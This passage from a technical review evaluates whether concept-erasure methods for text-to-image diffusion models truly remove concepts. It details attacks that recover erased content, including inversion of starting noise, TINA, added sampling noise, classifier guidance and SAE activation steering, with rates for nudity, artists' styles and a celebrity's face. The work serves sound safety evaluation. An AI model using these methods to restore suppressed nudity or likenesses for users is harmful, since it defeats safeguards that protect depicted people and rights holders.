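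A close copy would be less worrying if it required a bizarre starting noise that the model would never draw. Normal generation starts from $k = 16{,}384$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of such a vector is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z_T)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{T,i}^2$$

Random draws have an average NLL of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A lower NLL isn't necessarily better. A vector of zeros has the lowest possible NLL, about 15,000, but produces a poor picture because such inputs almost never occur in training.

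Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how far the recovered noises lie from typical random noise. Let $E$ be pictures of the erased concept, $R$ ordinary photographs without it and $N$ random noise. Their relative distance is

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\mathrm{NLL}(N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\mathrm{NLL}(N)\big)}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Successful erasure should produce a high value, while a value near 1 means that noises for the erased concept are about as typical as noises for ordinary photographs.

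| Concept | Detected, original model | Detected, ESD | $d$, original model | $d$, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 100% | 100% | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| Van Gogh | 88% | 88% | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Church | 96% | 96% | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Garbage truck | 82% | 84% | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| Parachute | 96% | 98% | 2.17 | 2.43 |
| Tench (a fish) | 78% | 78% | 0.52 | 0.42 |

ESD's value for parachutes is the highest of any erased model, and it barely exceeds the original model's. None of the nine methods changed a detection rate by more than four percentage points. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased information persists.

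The likelihood result supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The NLL formula depends only on the sum of squares, so it measures the length of the noise vector but not its direction. Reversing the sign of every number in the vector leaves the NLL unchanged but produces a different picture. A typical NLL rules out noise that is unusually large or small, but it doesn't show how often a random draw would lead to a church.

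The researchers also looked for many noises that lead to the same picture. They took a latent that decodes to an unrelated photograph, adjusted it until it decoded to the target picture, and inverted the result. Starting from different photographs, they found 1,000 well-separated noises that all reproduce one picture of a garbage truck in a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks. A developer therefore can't prevent the model from reproducing the picture by blocking noises one at a time. However, there are so many noises because the decoder turns many slightly different latents into nearly the same image, and ESD does not edit the decoder.

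A test by Rusanovsky and colleagues addresses the worry that inversion can reproduce any picture. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result in a model that had erased churches. The copy was much poorer, at 15 decibels, and the NLL rose from about 23,050 to 23,890, so the probe evidently relies on some knowledge of what pictures look like. The test doesn't show that it relies on knowledge of churches in particular, because a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, while the erased model should still be able to draw the stone, windows and sky that make up a church picture.

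### Inversion without text

*TINA* (Text-free Inversion Attack; Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the caption with an empty prompt, both to find the noise and to regenerate the picture. The prompted and unprompted predictions are then identical, so classifier-free guidance has no effect and the text cannot steer generation toward or away from the concept.

Standard inversion with an empty prompt recovered the layout of a Van Gogh picture but blurred the brushwork. TINA reduces the approximation error by treating the standard estimate of $z_t$ as a first guess and adjusting it to minimise

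$$L_t(z_t)=\big\lVert a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)-z_t\big\rVert^2$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The loss is zero when $z_t$ satisfies the exact equation. TINA makes 25 such adjustments at each of 50 steps and leaves the model's weights alone.

The target pictures came from the original model. For Van Gogh's style, TINA succeeded on 70% to 80% of pictures with seven of the eight erasure methods and on 44% with STEREO. For the tench, the only object in the main tests, it succeeded on 68% to 78% with all five methods. With STEREO it succeeded on 72%, while no text attack exceeded 2%. But the text attack UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style more often than TINA did from models erased with two older methods, Ablating Concepts (77% against 74%) and the adapter-based SPM (88% against 80%).

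The tench figures may be too high. *VisualErase* reports that the ImageNet classifier often labels fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench. A regenerated picture of an angler by a lake could therefore count as a success even if it shows no recognisable tench.

The accuracy of the inversion also strongly affects the result. On the ESD model for tench, standard inversion with a text prompt succeeded on 30% of pictures, TINA with too few adjustments on 46%, and full TINA on 70%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the 30% to the erased model's resistance to the concept's name. But standard inversion also lacked TINA's corrections, and Rusanovsky and colleagues, who used captions with a more accurate inversion, detected a tench in 78% of pictures from an ESD model. Much of the gap may therefore come from approximation error.

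*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) proposes treating a failed inversion as evidence that the concept was removed. It calls the forgetting "short-term" if inversion reproduces images of the concept, and "long-term" if the recovered latents deviate from the original model's. But the result also depends on the inversion method. With an empty prompt, EasyInv, a general-purpose method, recovered the tench from the STEREO model in 24% of cases, compared with 72% for TINA. A tester who had only EasyInv could easily have overestimated the erasure.

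STEREO's lower score for Van Gogh may reflect a real loss. The failures that Xiang and colleagues show keep the layout but lose the palette and brushwork. They suggest that STEREO's adversarial training disturbed the model's visual representations, and that a style is easier to disrupt than an object because the network stores it more diffusely. They tested neither explanation directly.

Xiang and colleagues collected 50 recovered noises for each of four erased objects. The noises didn't separate by object, but the internal activations they produced in the U-Net formed clear clusters. The researchers take this as confirmation that the erased knowledge persists. However, pictures of parachutes and churches differ in colour, shape and background, so a network might produce separate clusters for them without knowing either object. Pictures of something the model had never learned would have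 made a useful comparison.

A starting noise can also carry far more information than a learned word. Textual inversion fits 768 numbers to a whole concept, while diffusion inversion fits 16,384 numbers to each picture, as many as the finished latent contains. The tester gives the model a code specific to the picture, and the model turns that code back into an image. Running the same probe on an untrained network would help show how much of the result depends on what the model has learned.

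### Why these routes stay open

Many erasure methods were not designed to stop a model from generating a concept without its prompt. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), which introduced the FMN method, defines concept forgetting as the "disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", with the aim of preserving as much of the model's generative ability as possible. By that standard, a model that no longer responds to "Van Gogh" has forgotten him, even if it can still reproduce his style from a suitable noise input.

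If UCE leaves the keys and values for an empty prompt nearly unchanged, the network's predictions for that prompt hardly change either, so noise that produces a church in the original model will produce much the same church in the erased one. ESD's training target does not require the empty-prompt prediction to change, although fine-tuning may change it as a side effect.

Inpainting and diffusion completion can also bring a concept back when the edit that removed it responds mainly to words. The latent already contains part of the concept and denoising continues it, so the edit is unlikely to interfere.

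### Erasure trained on pictures

*VisualErase*, from October 2026, tries to change how the model denoises pictures of the concept, with or without a prompt. Its training data are pairs of images. For Van Gogh, the developers took 100 pictures in his style and made ten realistic versions of each, using edge and depth maps to keep the same scene. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the source latent $z^{\text{src}}$ and train the network to denoise it toward the realistic counterpart $z^{\text{ref}}$. In the notation used for DDIM, the noise prediction that leads there is

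$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t=\frac{z^{\text{src}}_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}
=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\big(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second form shows that the network learns to treat the difference between the Van Gogh picture and the realistic one as noise to remove, along with the real noise. This difference has a weight of about 0.58 at $\alpha_t = 0.25$, and the weight grows as the picture becomes clearer.

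Training applies this target twice, once with the picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt. A retention term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures close to the original model's. The developers tested the parts separately with TINA+, a later version of TINA. They measured general image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and the original model scores 14.0.

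| Training for Van Gogh | Style recovered by TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With an empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with retention | 0% | 14.7 |

This is the most direct evidence that a picture can still bring back a concept after erasure tied to a prompt. The first two rows use the same pictures and denoising target, and differ only in the text the network receives during training.

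The recovery rate also depends on which layers are trained. When the developers trained only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the part that UCE and RECE edit, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 2%. When they trained only self-attention, the rates were 0% for TINA+ and 6% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The final version trains both kinds of attention and brings both rates to zero.

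The other models in the Van Gogh comparison did much worse. TINA+ recovered the style from them in 46% to 74% of cases. The contrast was sharpest for Taylor Swift's face. After STEREO had erased it, six text attacks all failed, but TINA+ recovered her likeness in 94% of cases, compared with 6% for *VisualErase*.

For nudity, the result depends on the detector. Under a strict rule that requires recognisable explicit anatomy, *VisualErase* scores 0% and STEREO 47.5%. Under NudeNet, a common nudity detector, they score 19.5% and 97.5%. The developers show that NudeNet also flags clothed people and blurred shapes. Their stricter rule raised no false alarms in a calibration set but missed 4 of 19 genuine cases, so it probably undercounts. *VisualErase* does much better than STEREO under either detector, but NudeNet's result makes complete removal less certain.

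Largely the same researchers developed TINA, TINA+ and *VisualErase*. *VisualErase* trains the model's empty-prompt predictions on noised pictures of the concept, the same route that TINA+ uses. A low TINA+ score is therefore weaker evidence of removal here than for a model without such training, just as low scores on text probes are weaker evidence for AdvUnlearn and STEREO. The seven attacks in the evaluation include neither inpainting nor diffusion completion. Training on noised Van Gogh pictures might well help against both, but the 100 source images cover only part of what the original model can generate in his style.

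## Can steering the generation process bring the concept back?

A tester who controls the sampling code can intervene while the image is being generated, without changing the prompt or the weights. The noise-based probe adds extra noise at each step, classifier-guided probing pushes the latent toward the concept, and SAE-Audit changes the activations passed between the U-Net's layers. The classifier and the audit both add some information about the concept, but the noise adds none, so a church recovered with the noise-based probe is stronger evidence that the model still has the concept.

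### Adding more noise

The usual check often relies on deterministic sampling, with $\sigma_t = 0$ in the DDIM update. Lu and colleagues switch the random term $\sigma_t\epsilon_t$ on and enlarge it beyond its normal range with a factor $\eta$:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{\big|1-\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\,\sigma_t^2\big|}\;\hat\epsilon + \eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary stochastic update. Larger values replace more of the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ with fresh noise. Late in generation, $\eta\sigma_t^2$ can exceed $1-\alpha_{t-1}$, so the absolute value keeps the quantity under the square root from being negative.

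For example, if $\alpha$ rises from 0.25 to 0.36 in one step, the new latent should contain noise with a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The standard $\sigma_t$ is about 0.51 here, so at $\eta = 1$ the two noise terms contribute 0.38 and 0.26, which add up to 0.64. At $\eta = 1.85$ they contribute about 0.16 and 0.89, or 1.05 in total. The latent is then much noisier than those the network was trained on for that step, and too much excess noise ruins the image. Lu and colleagues limited $\eta$ to between 0.95 and 1.85, judging by eye that higher values left the images too noisy and lower values left the objects blurred.

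They tried six values of $\eta$ (1.0, 1.17, 1.34, 1.51, 1.68 and 1.85) and multiplied the added noise by a further factor of 1.00, 1.02, 1.03 or 1.04, which gave 24 images per prompt. They then used CLIP to pick the image that best matched the concept's name and counted only that one.

Fresh noise can undo an early turn away from the concept. Under guidance-based avoidance, the noise may, at any step, move the latent back to a state from which the network can complete a church. After destruction-based removal, the same noise should rarely bring the church back.

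The table compares the probe with ordinary samplers by ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on the erased concepts. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) is the older random sampler that DDIM generalises.

| Sampling | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual check | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| DDIM with $\eta = 1$ | 13.8% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| DDPM | 13.0% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| Noise-based probe, best of 24 | 27.7% | 30.7% | 21.9% |

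The two ordinary random samplers agree closely, as expected, because DDIM with $\eta = 1$ adds about as much noise as DDPM. Both are surprisingly effective at bringing the concept back. For UCE, ordinary randomness raises the rate by 14 points, and the special probe adds fewer than four. Many image-generation programs let users pick a random sampler from a menu, so someone could bring the concept back by accident. A tester who uses only deterministic sampling can miss this.

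The last row is harder to interpret because the probe keeps the best of 24 images, and making more attempts raises the success rate even without extra noise. If each image had an independent 1% chance of showing the concept, which is ESD-u's rate in the usual check, then $1-0.99^{24}$, or about 21% of prompts, would produce it at least once. At 13.8% per image, 24 independent attempts would succeed for 97% of prompts, far above the 27.7% observed, so the attempts evidently aren't independent. Some concepts may return easily and others hardly at all, the noisiest settings may do worse than the ordinary ones, or CLIP may select the wrong image. To isolate the effect of the extra noise, a tester would have to give the ordinary samplers 24 attempts per prompt and use CLIP to select the best image in the same way.

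Shi and colleagues tested the noise-based probe with a single image per prompt and seed, using only cases in which the erased model had not shown the concept in ordinary generation. The probe brought the concept back in 4% of all cases and 9% of those involving objects. Their concepts and detectors differ from those of Lu and colleagues, but the low rate is consistent with the suspicion that much of the probe's success comes from repeated attempts.

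The CLIP score is also useless for judging this probe, because the probe selects the image with the highest CLIP score. In the sampler comparison, the selected UCE images average 30.7, slightly above the original model's 30.2, yet ResNet-50 recognises the concept in only 21.9% of them. The classification results are therefore a better measure.

Still, the probe can find concepts that a text search misses. Lu and colleagues show examples in which added noise brings back churches after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk have both failed. Because the examples were selected, they don't show how often this happens. They do prove that the model tested can still draw a church from its ordinary prompt, since neither the prompt nor the random noise contains a picture of one.

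### Steering with a classifier

Random movement reaches the concept only by luck, so Lu and colleagues also tried a directed version, based on an older technique called classifier guidance. They trained a small classifier on noisy latents to estimate $p_\phi(c\mid z_t,t)$, the probability that a half-finished picture contains the concept $c$. The classifier also receives the step number $t$, since a church looks very different at the start and end of generation.

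At each step, the probe computes how the classifier's loss would change if each number in the latent changed slightly. For a yes-or-no classifier whose desired answer is "yes", the binary cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_\phi$, so the gradient is

$$g_t = \nabla_{z_t}\big[-\log p_\phi(c\mid z_t,t)\big]$$

The probe then moves the latent against this gradient, in an update of the form

$$z_t \;\leftarrow\; z_t - s_{\text{clf}}\,\lambda_t\,g_t$$

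Here $s_{\text{clf}}$ sets the strength of the push and $\lambda_t$ scales it to the current noise level, so the latent moves further while it is noisy. The gradient runs only through the small classifier, so the probe takes less compute than a search that differentiates through the whole U-Net. The push also weakens as the classifier's output $p_\phi$ rises. If $p_\phi = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$ for a score $a$, then $-g_t = (1-p_\phi)\,\nabla a$. The factor $1-p_\phi$ is 0.9 when the predicted probability of the concept is 10% and 0.01 when it is 99%.

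Bayes' rule shows which part of the work the erased model still has to do:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t\mid c) = \nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t) + \nabla_{z_t}\log p(c\mid z_t)$$

The left side is the direction that makes a latent a more likely picture of a church. The first term on the right is the direction that makes it a more likely picture of any kind. A diffusion model's noise prediction without a prompt approximates this direction, after a change of sign and scale. The second term comes from the classifier. An erasure that only breaks the link between the word "church" and the image leaves the first term almost unchanged, so the classifier can replace the missing link. Destruction-based removal changes the first term, which then counteracts the classifier's term.

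The abstract of the conference version of Lu and colleagues' paper lists classifier guidance among the probes but gives no scores. The accuracies below come from a third-party summary and are provisional, although the summary's figures for the other probes match the researchers' own. The summary gives no result for ESD-u.

| Model | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance with added noise |
|---|---|---|
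| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both kinds of steering, UCE comes close to the original model's rate of about 78%. Combining them makes sense in principle, since noise keeps the latent moving and the classifier directs that movement. But the benefit varies, from about 30 points for UCE and 26 for ESD-x to 15 for STEREO and five or fewer for the others.

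The result for Task Vector stands out because textual inversion recovered only 6.2% from the same kind of model. Steering the latent often brought the concept back in this model, though a learned word apparently couldn't. STEREO also looks less secure than it did under text attacks, at least when noise is used with the classifier.

UCE and RECE edit the same two matrices and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the classifier's success depended only on what the model can generate without a prompt, the probe should bring the concept back at about the same rate for both. RECE's much lower rate suggests that the prompt still matters. The probe keeps the concept's name in the prompt, and RECE's stronger edit may counteract the classifier's guidance more than UCE's does. Also running the probe with an empty prompt would help show whether the concept fails to return because of the prompt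 or because the model can't generate it.

A classifier could in principle draw the object by itself, through many small changes to the image. The results for gradient ascent make this less likely, since the same kind of guidance almost never produced a recognisable object after that method was used. This evidence isn't conclusive, because gradient ascent also damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated objects, and a damaged model might fail to turn even good guidance into a recognisable picture.

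According to the summary, the researchers trained the classifier for 70 passes over the data. Each batch contained seven noisy versions of the examples, mostly at high noise levels. This focus fits the purpose, because composition is settled early in generation, when noise is high. The researchers then tested 24 guidance strengths, so here too part of the success may come from having many attempts.

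### Finding a direction inside the network

Shi and colleagues intervene deeper in the model by changing its activations, the numbers that one layer of the U-Net passes to the next. They compare the activations of the original and erased models to find what the erasure weakened, then add it back while the erased model generates a picture.

For each position in the image, a layer produces a vector of hundreds of numbers. A single number in it rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If $\tilde h$ is the vector after rescaling each channel to a common range, the SAE computes

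$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\tilde h-b_d)+b_e)\big), \qquad \tilde h \approx W_d f + b_d$$

where $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are trained weights. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest of the rest. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the feature's direction in the layer. Shi and colleagues use $K = 32$ and four times as many features as the layer has channels. For a layer with 1,280 channels, each vector becomes a sum of at most 32 out of 5,120 directions.

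They train each SAE only on activations from the original model, then apply it to activations from both models. This lets them compare the models using a single dictionary that the erasure did not influence.

The prompts are written in matched pairs to find features that belong to the concept and not to its surroundings. Each pair describes the same scene and differs only in the subject, for example a cat in one prompt and a dog in the other. Each concept has five kinds of scene, with four pairs per scene and ten random seeds, which gives 200 combinations. Three kinds of scene are used to find the features, one to choose the strength of the intervention, and one for the final test. The final test therefore uses new scenes but reuses the same seeds.

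A combination counts only if the original model draws the concept when asked and doesn't draw it for the matched prompt, and if the erased model fails to draw it. About a fifth of the candidates drop out because the erased model still draws the concept without help. Every later success therefore starts from a picture in which the detector did not find the concept.

For each feature $i$, the researchers take its average activity under the "cat" prompt and subtract its activity under the matched "dog" prompt. Let $\mu_{N,i}$ be the mean difference in the original model, $\mu_{E,i}$ the mean in the erased model and $\mathrm{sd}_i$ the spread in the original model across prompts and seeds. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they compute

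$$A_i = \frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{\mathrm{sd}_i}, \qquad R_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_{N,i})\,\mu_{E,i}}{|\mu_{N,i}|},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad V_i = A_i\,(1-R_i)$$

$A_i$ is large when the feature responds to cats strongly and consistently. $R_i$ is the fraction of that response left after erasure, and the clip keeps it between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature's mean difference is 2.0 in the original model, with a spread of 0.5, and 0.4 in the erased model. Then $A_i = 4$, $R_i = 0.2$ and $V_i = 3.2$. If the erased model's difference were 1.8 instead, $V_i$ would fall to 0.4 and the feature would probably not be selected.

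The audit selects the ten highest-scoring features in each of three layers. It builds a vector $\pi$ that holds $\mu_{N,i}$ for the selected features and zero for all others, and adds $\gamma\pi$ to the features during generation, where $\gamma$ is the strength. An SAE never reconstructs a vector perfectly, so the audit also restores whatever the SAE left out:

$$\tilde h' = \big[W_d(f+\gamma\pi)+b_d\big] + \big[\tilde h - (W_d f + b_d)\big] = \tilde h + \gamma\,W_d\,\pi$$

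Everything cancels except a fixed direction, $W_d\pi$, so the SAE's errors do not damage the image, and the intervention is the same at every position, at all 50 steps and for every test prompt. In one case the researchers degraded the dictionary until it explained 47% of the variation in the activations instead of 78%, and recovery did not change.

The audit changes only the prompted prediction, so classifier-free guidance amplifies its effect on the picture.

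Any strong disturbance might break a fragile erasure, so Shi and colleagues use a random direction as a control. They create it by shuffling the values in $\pi$ and assigning them to an equal number of other features. They try seven strengths from 0.5 to 32 on the validation scene, keep the one that gives the concept's direction the highest detector score, and use the same strength for the random direction. They count a concept as recovered when its direction beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and a paired statistical test confirms the difference.

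### What the injected directions brought back

Shi and colleagues tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods include SPEED and SDErasure, which changed only cross-attention weights in the tested models. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough eligible images. The table shows a selection of the results. In each pair, the first figure is the success rate with the concept's direction and the second is the rate with a random direction.

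| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 62% / 0% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 92% / 4% | 56% / 0% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% / 6% | 48% / 0% | 59% / 5% | 77% / 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 78% / 0% | 91% / 0% |
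| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% | not tested |
| Monet | 47% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% / 3% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 0% |

Steering brought back objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles and copyrighted subjects in 14 of 39. In a typical success, the UCE model produced cats 76% of the time when steered with the cat direction and never with a random one. Monet's style did not return under any of the six methods.

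For these figures, the researchers ran the whole audit with two different ways of choosing the three layers and reported whichever gave the stronger result on the test scene. The first criterion ranks layers by the size of the concept's effect relative to its variation across prompts and seeds, and the second by the size of the effect relative to the layer's background activity. Of the 67 combinations, 22 pass with the first criterion, 37 with the second, and 40 with at least one of them. The choice matters most for ESD-u, where the audit recovers no concepts with the first criterion and five with the second. Picking the better result after seeing both favours the audit, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory because test results had also influenced other design decisions.

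In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the intervention in advance and generated new images of cats with the UCE model. The cat direction succeeded in 7 of 48 images (15%) and the random direction in none. The effect is therefore real for this model, but it is far smaller than 76% and below the researchers' own 20-point threshold. Three people also rated a sample of images from the same erased model. They found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images with the cat direction and 1 of 20 with a random one, so the detector's successes can't all be false alarms.

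A pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, a different text-to-image model, gave a less clear result. After English springer spaniels were erased, steering along the concept's direction brought the concept back in 11 of 48 images, and steering along random directions did so in 8. This three-image difference is weak evidence that the method also works on FLUX.1-schnell.

The high scores for bicycles are also hard to interpret. In four of the models, including UCE and MACE, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the person the prompt had asked for. The detector counted these as bicycles. In the SDErasure model, steering in random directions produced a detected bicycle in 44% of images, compared with 81% for the bicycle direction. Either the detector too easily counts bicycle-like clutter as a bicycle, or this erasure is so fragile that almost any disturbance undoes it.

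To catch such cases, Shi and colleagues use CLIP image embeddings to check whether the new picture still resembles the erased model's picture of the same scene. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 pass, but passing doesn't establish that the concept itself is present. Other failures show cat fur without a cat. Seurat's rate is 94% under ESD-x, compared with 84% for the original model, perhaps because the direction adds dots of colour more heavily than Seurat's name did. When the researchers gave the detector "pointillism" as a competing label in two of the Seurat cases, the results changed.

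### Other directions and a warning about Monet

An audit can score zero because it chose the wrong direction. Shi and colleagues compared their direction with several alternatives that needed the same access. One, the dense mean difference, does not use the SAE. It averages the activations for the concept's prompts, subtracts the average for the matched prompts and adds the whole difference. Another reverses SAeUron, an erasure method that suppresses a concept's SAE features, to strengthen them instead. The table gives average success rates over the 67 combinations with the second layer criterion.

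| Direction added | All concepts | Objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit | 40% | 68% | 24% |
| Reversed SAeUron | 35% | 62% | 22% |
| Dense mean difference | 20% | 20% | 37% |
| Another concept's SAE direction | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The dense direction did worse on objects but better on styles, and it brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and the painter Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. The zeros in Monet's row therefore show only that the 30 selected features did not recover his style, not that the erased models have lost it. A style may involve small changes across many features, which a short list would miss.

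Another concept's direction is a better control than a random one because it contains real visual content. Its low score shows that the content of the direction matters. But that content comes from the original model, and Shi and colleagues found that a concept's direction could produce that concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Recovering an image of a cat therefore shows that the erased model responds to a cat direction from outside, but not how much information about cats the erased model still contained.

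The reason for choosing weakened features is also less secure than it appears, because during the audit each model works on its own half-finished picture. Once the original model has begun to draw a cat and the erased model has begun something else, cat features will be weaker in the erased model, even in layers that the edit never touched. Shi and colleagues checked this for cats and UCE by giving both models identical latents, steps and prompts. Features were still weaker in the erased model, so part of the change comes from the edit. But the list of selected features changed greatly, with an overlap equivalent to about 8 of 30. They did not test whether directions built from the new list would bring cats back.

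In another comparison on the same model, with equal strength and the same layers, steering with features chosen by SAeUron's rule succeeded in 21 of 48 images, while steering with the weakened features succeeded in 8. The weakened features may help explain what an erasure did, but they aren't necessarily the best ones for undoing it.

### What each probe requires

All three probes need the erased model's weights and control over how it runs. A user of a commercial image generator normally has neither, although some services let users change the sampler. The probes differ a lot in what else they need.

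| Requirement | Noise-based probe | Classifier guidance | SAE-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | No | Yes |
| Labelled images | No | Yes, to train a classifier for each concept | No, but it needs matched prompts and a reliable detector |
| Access during generation | Sampling formula | Latent at every step | Activations inside the U-Net |
| Extra training | None | One small classifier | Three SAEs for each audit |
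| Settings tried | 24 combinations of noise levels | 24 strengths | 7 strengths and 2 ways of choosing layers |

A tester with only the erased model can start with the noise-based probe and an ordinary random sampler. These require little more than a change to the sampling settings and a way to score the images. Classifier guidance takes more preparation, and a poor classifier can produce a false negative. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise churches by blue sky will push the image toward blue sky rather than toward a church.

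If a company releases only the erased version of its model, outsiders can't run SAE-Audit, because both the dictionary and the injected direction come from the original model. The company can still run it before release. It can also settle on the layers, features and strength before generating the test images, which would avoid the gap between 76% and 15% that appeared for the cat.

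## Where do the tests disagree, and why?

Lu and colleagues ran most of these probes on the same erased models, so the gaps between the probes' scores can't be due to one laboratory erasing a concept more thoroughly than another. They used seven erasure methods to remove ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one concept at a time. The objects were the tench, English springer spaniel, airliner, garbage truck, church, parachute, golf ball, French horn, chainsaw and cassette player. The styles were those of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They generated more than 100,000 images in total.

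### The same models under different probes

The table shows how often the classifier ranked the erased concept first. In the two completion columns, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model did the rest. The last column covers the other twelve concepts, which each model should still be able to draw.

| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Noise-based probe | Unrelated concepts |
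|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
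| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The published standard deviations are all below four points, so chance doesn't explain the larger conflicts, though none were published for the noise-based probe. The percentages probably describe only the ten objects, because the paper's appendix leaves styles out of the average, even though its main text mentions a style classifier.

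RECE ranks among the strongest methods when tested with UnlearnDiffAtk (7.2%) but among the weakest when tested with textual inversion (58.2%), even though both probes work through text.

Part of the gap may come from the effort put into each attack. Textual inversion trained each new word on 100 pictures for 3,000 steps, while UnlearnDiffAtk had 30 prompts per concept and 40 optimisation steps per attempt. But the difference in effort was the same for UCE and RECE, and textual inversion recovered 2.7 times as much as UnlearnDiffAtk from UCE and eight times as much from RECE. RECE's extra rounds of erasure therefore seem to protect mainly against strings of real tokens. Diffusion completion supports the textual inversion result. After the original model had run ten steps, RECE models turned 45.4% of the unfinished pictures into the erased concept.

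STEREO scores below 7% under both text probes and has the lowest score of all under added noise. Its score also stays low when the original model runs five steps, but jumps to 21.2% with ten. Models edited by gradient ascent received the same kind of unfinished pictures and completed only 3.2% of them as the erased concept, so ten steps by the original model don't guarantee a recovery. STEREO models can apparently finish some pictures of an erased concept even though they almost never start one themselves.

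In a third conflict, UCE leaks more than ESD-u under textual inversion, UnlearnDiffAtk and completion, but less under added noise. The first half is easy to explain, because a learned word can bypass UCE's redirected embeddings, whereas ESD-u changes layers that every prompt passes through. The noise-based probe keeps the original name in the prompt, so UCE's redirection still applies. That would lower UCE's score, but it doesn't explain why ESD-u's is as high as 27.7%.

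### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues explain the broad pattern by distinguishing two mechanisms. Guidance-based avoidance leaves the model as likely as before to produce pictures of the concept without a prompt, while destruction-based removal makes such pictures unlikely even if a prompt still steers toward them.

Suppose 10% of the original model's unprompted images show a church (the real share would be far smaller). After avoidance the share is still 10%, and after removal it is 0.1%. If neither erased model draws a church when the prompt is "church", both get a perfect score on the usual check.

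A probe can separate them. Imagine one that works without the name and multiplies the odds of a church by a factor $k$. If $p$ is the share of churches in unprompted images, the share under the probe is

$$p' = \frac{k\,p}{1-p+k\,p}$$

With $k = 100$, the avoidance model draws a church in about 92% of images and the removal model in about 9%. With $k = 10{,}000$, the removal model's rate rises to 91%. Removal in this sense is a matter of degree, and a large enough $k$ can overcome it.

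The same point limits Lu and colleagues' proof sketch for their noise-based probe. They treat generation with added noise as a random process that can reach any region near its usual path. If the erased model still gives weak signals of the concept in one of those regions, it has a nonzero probability of producing the concept. They assume that some of the concept is left in the model, and they set no lower limit on the probability, which could be one in a billion.

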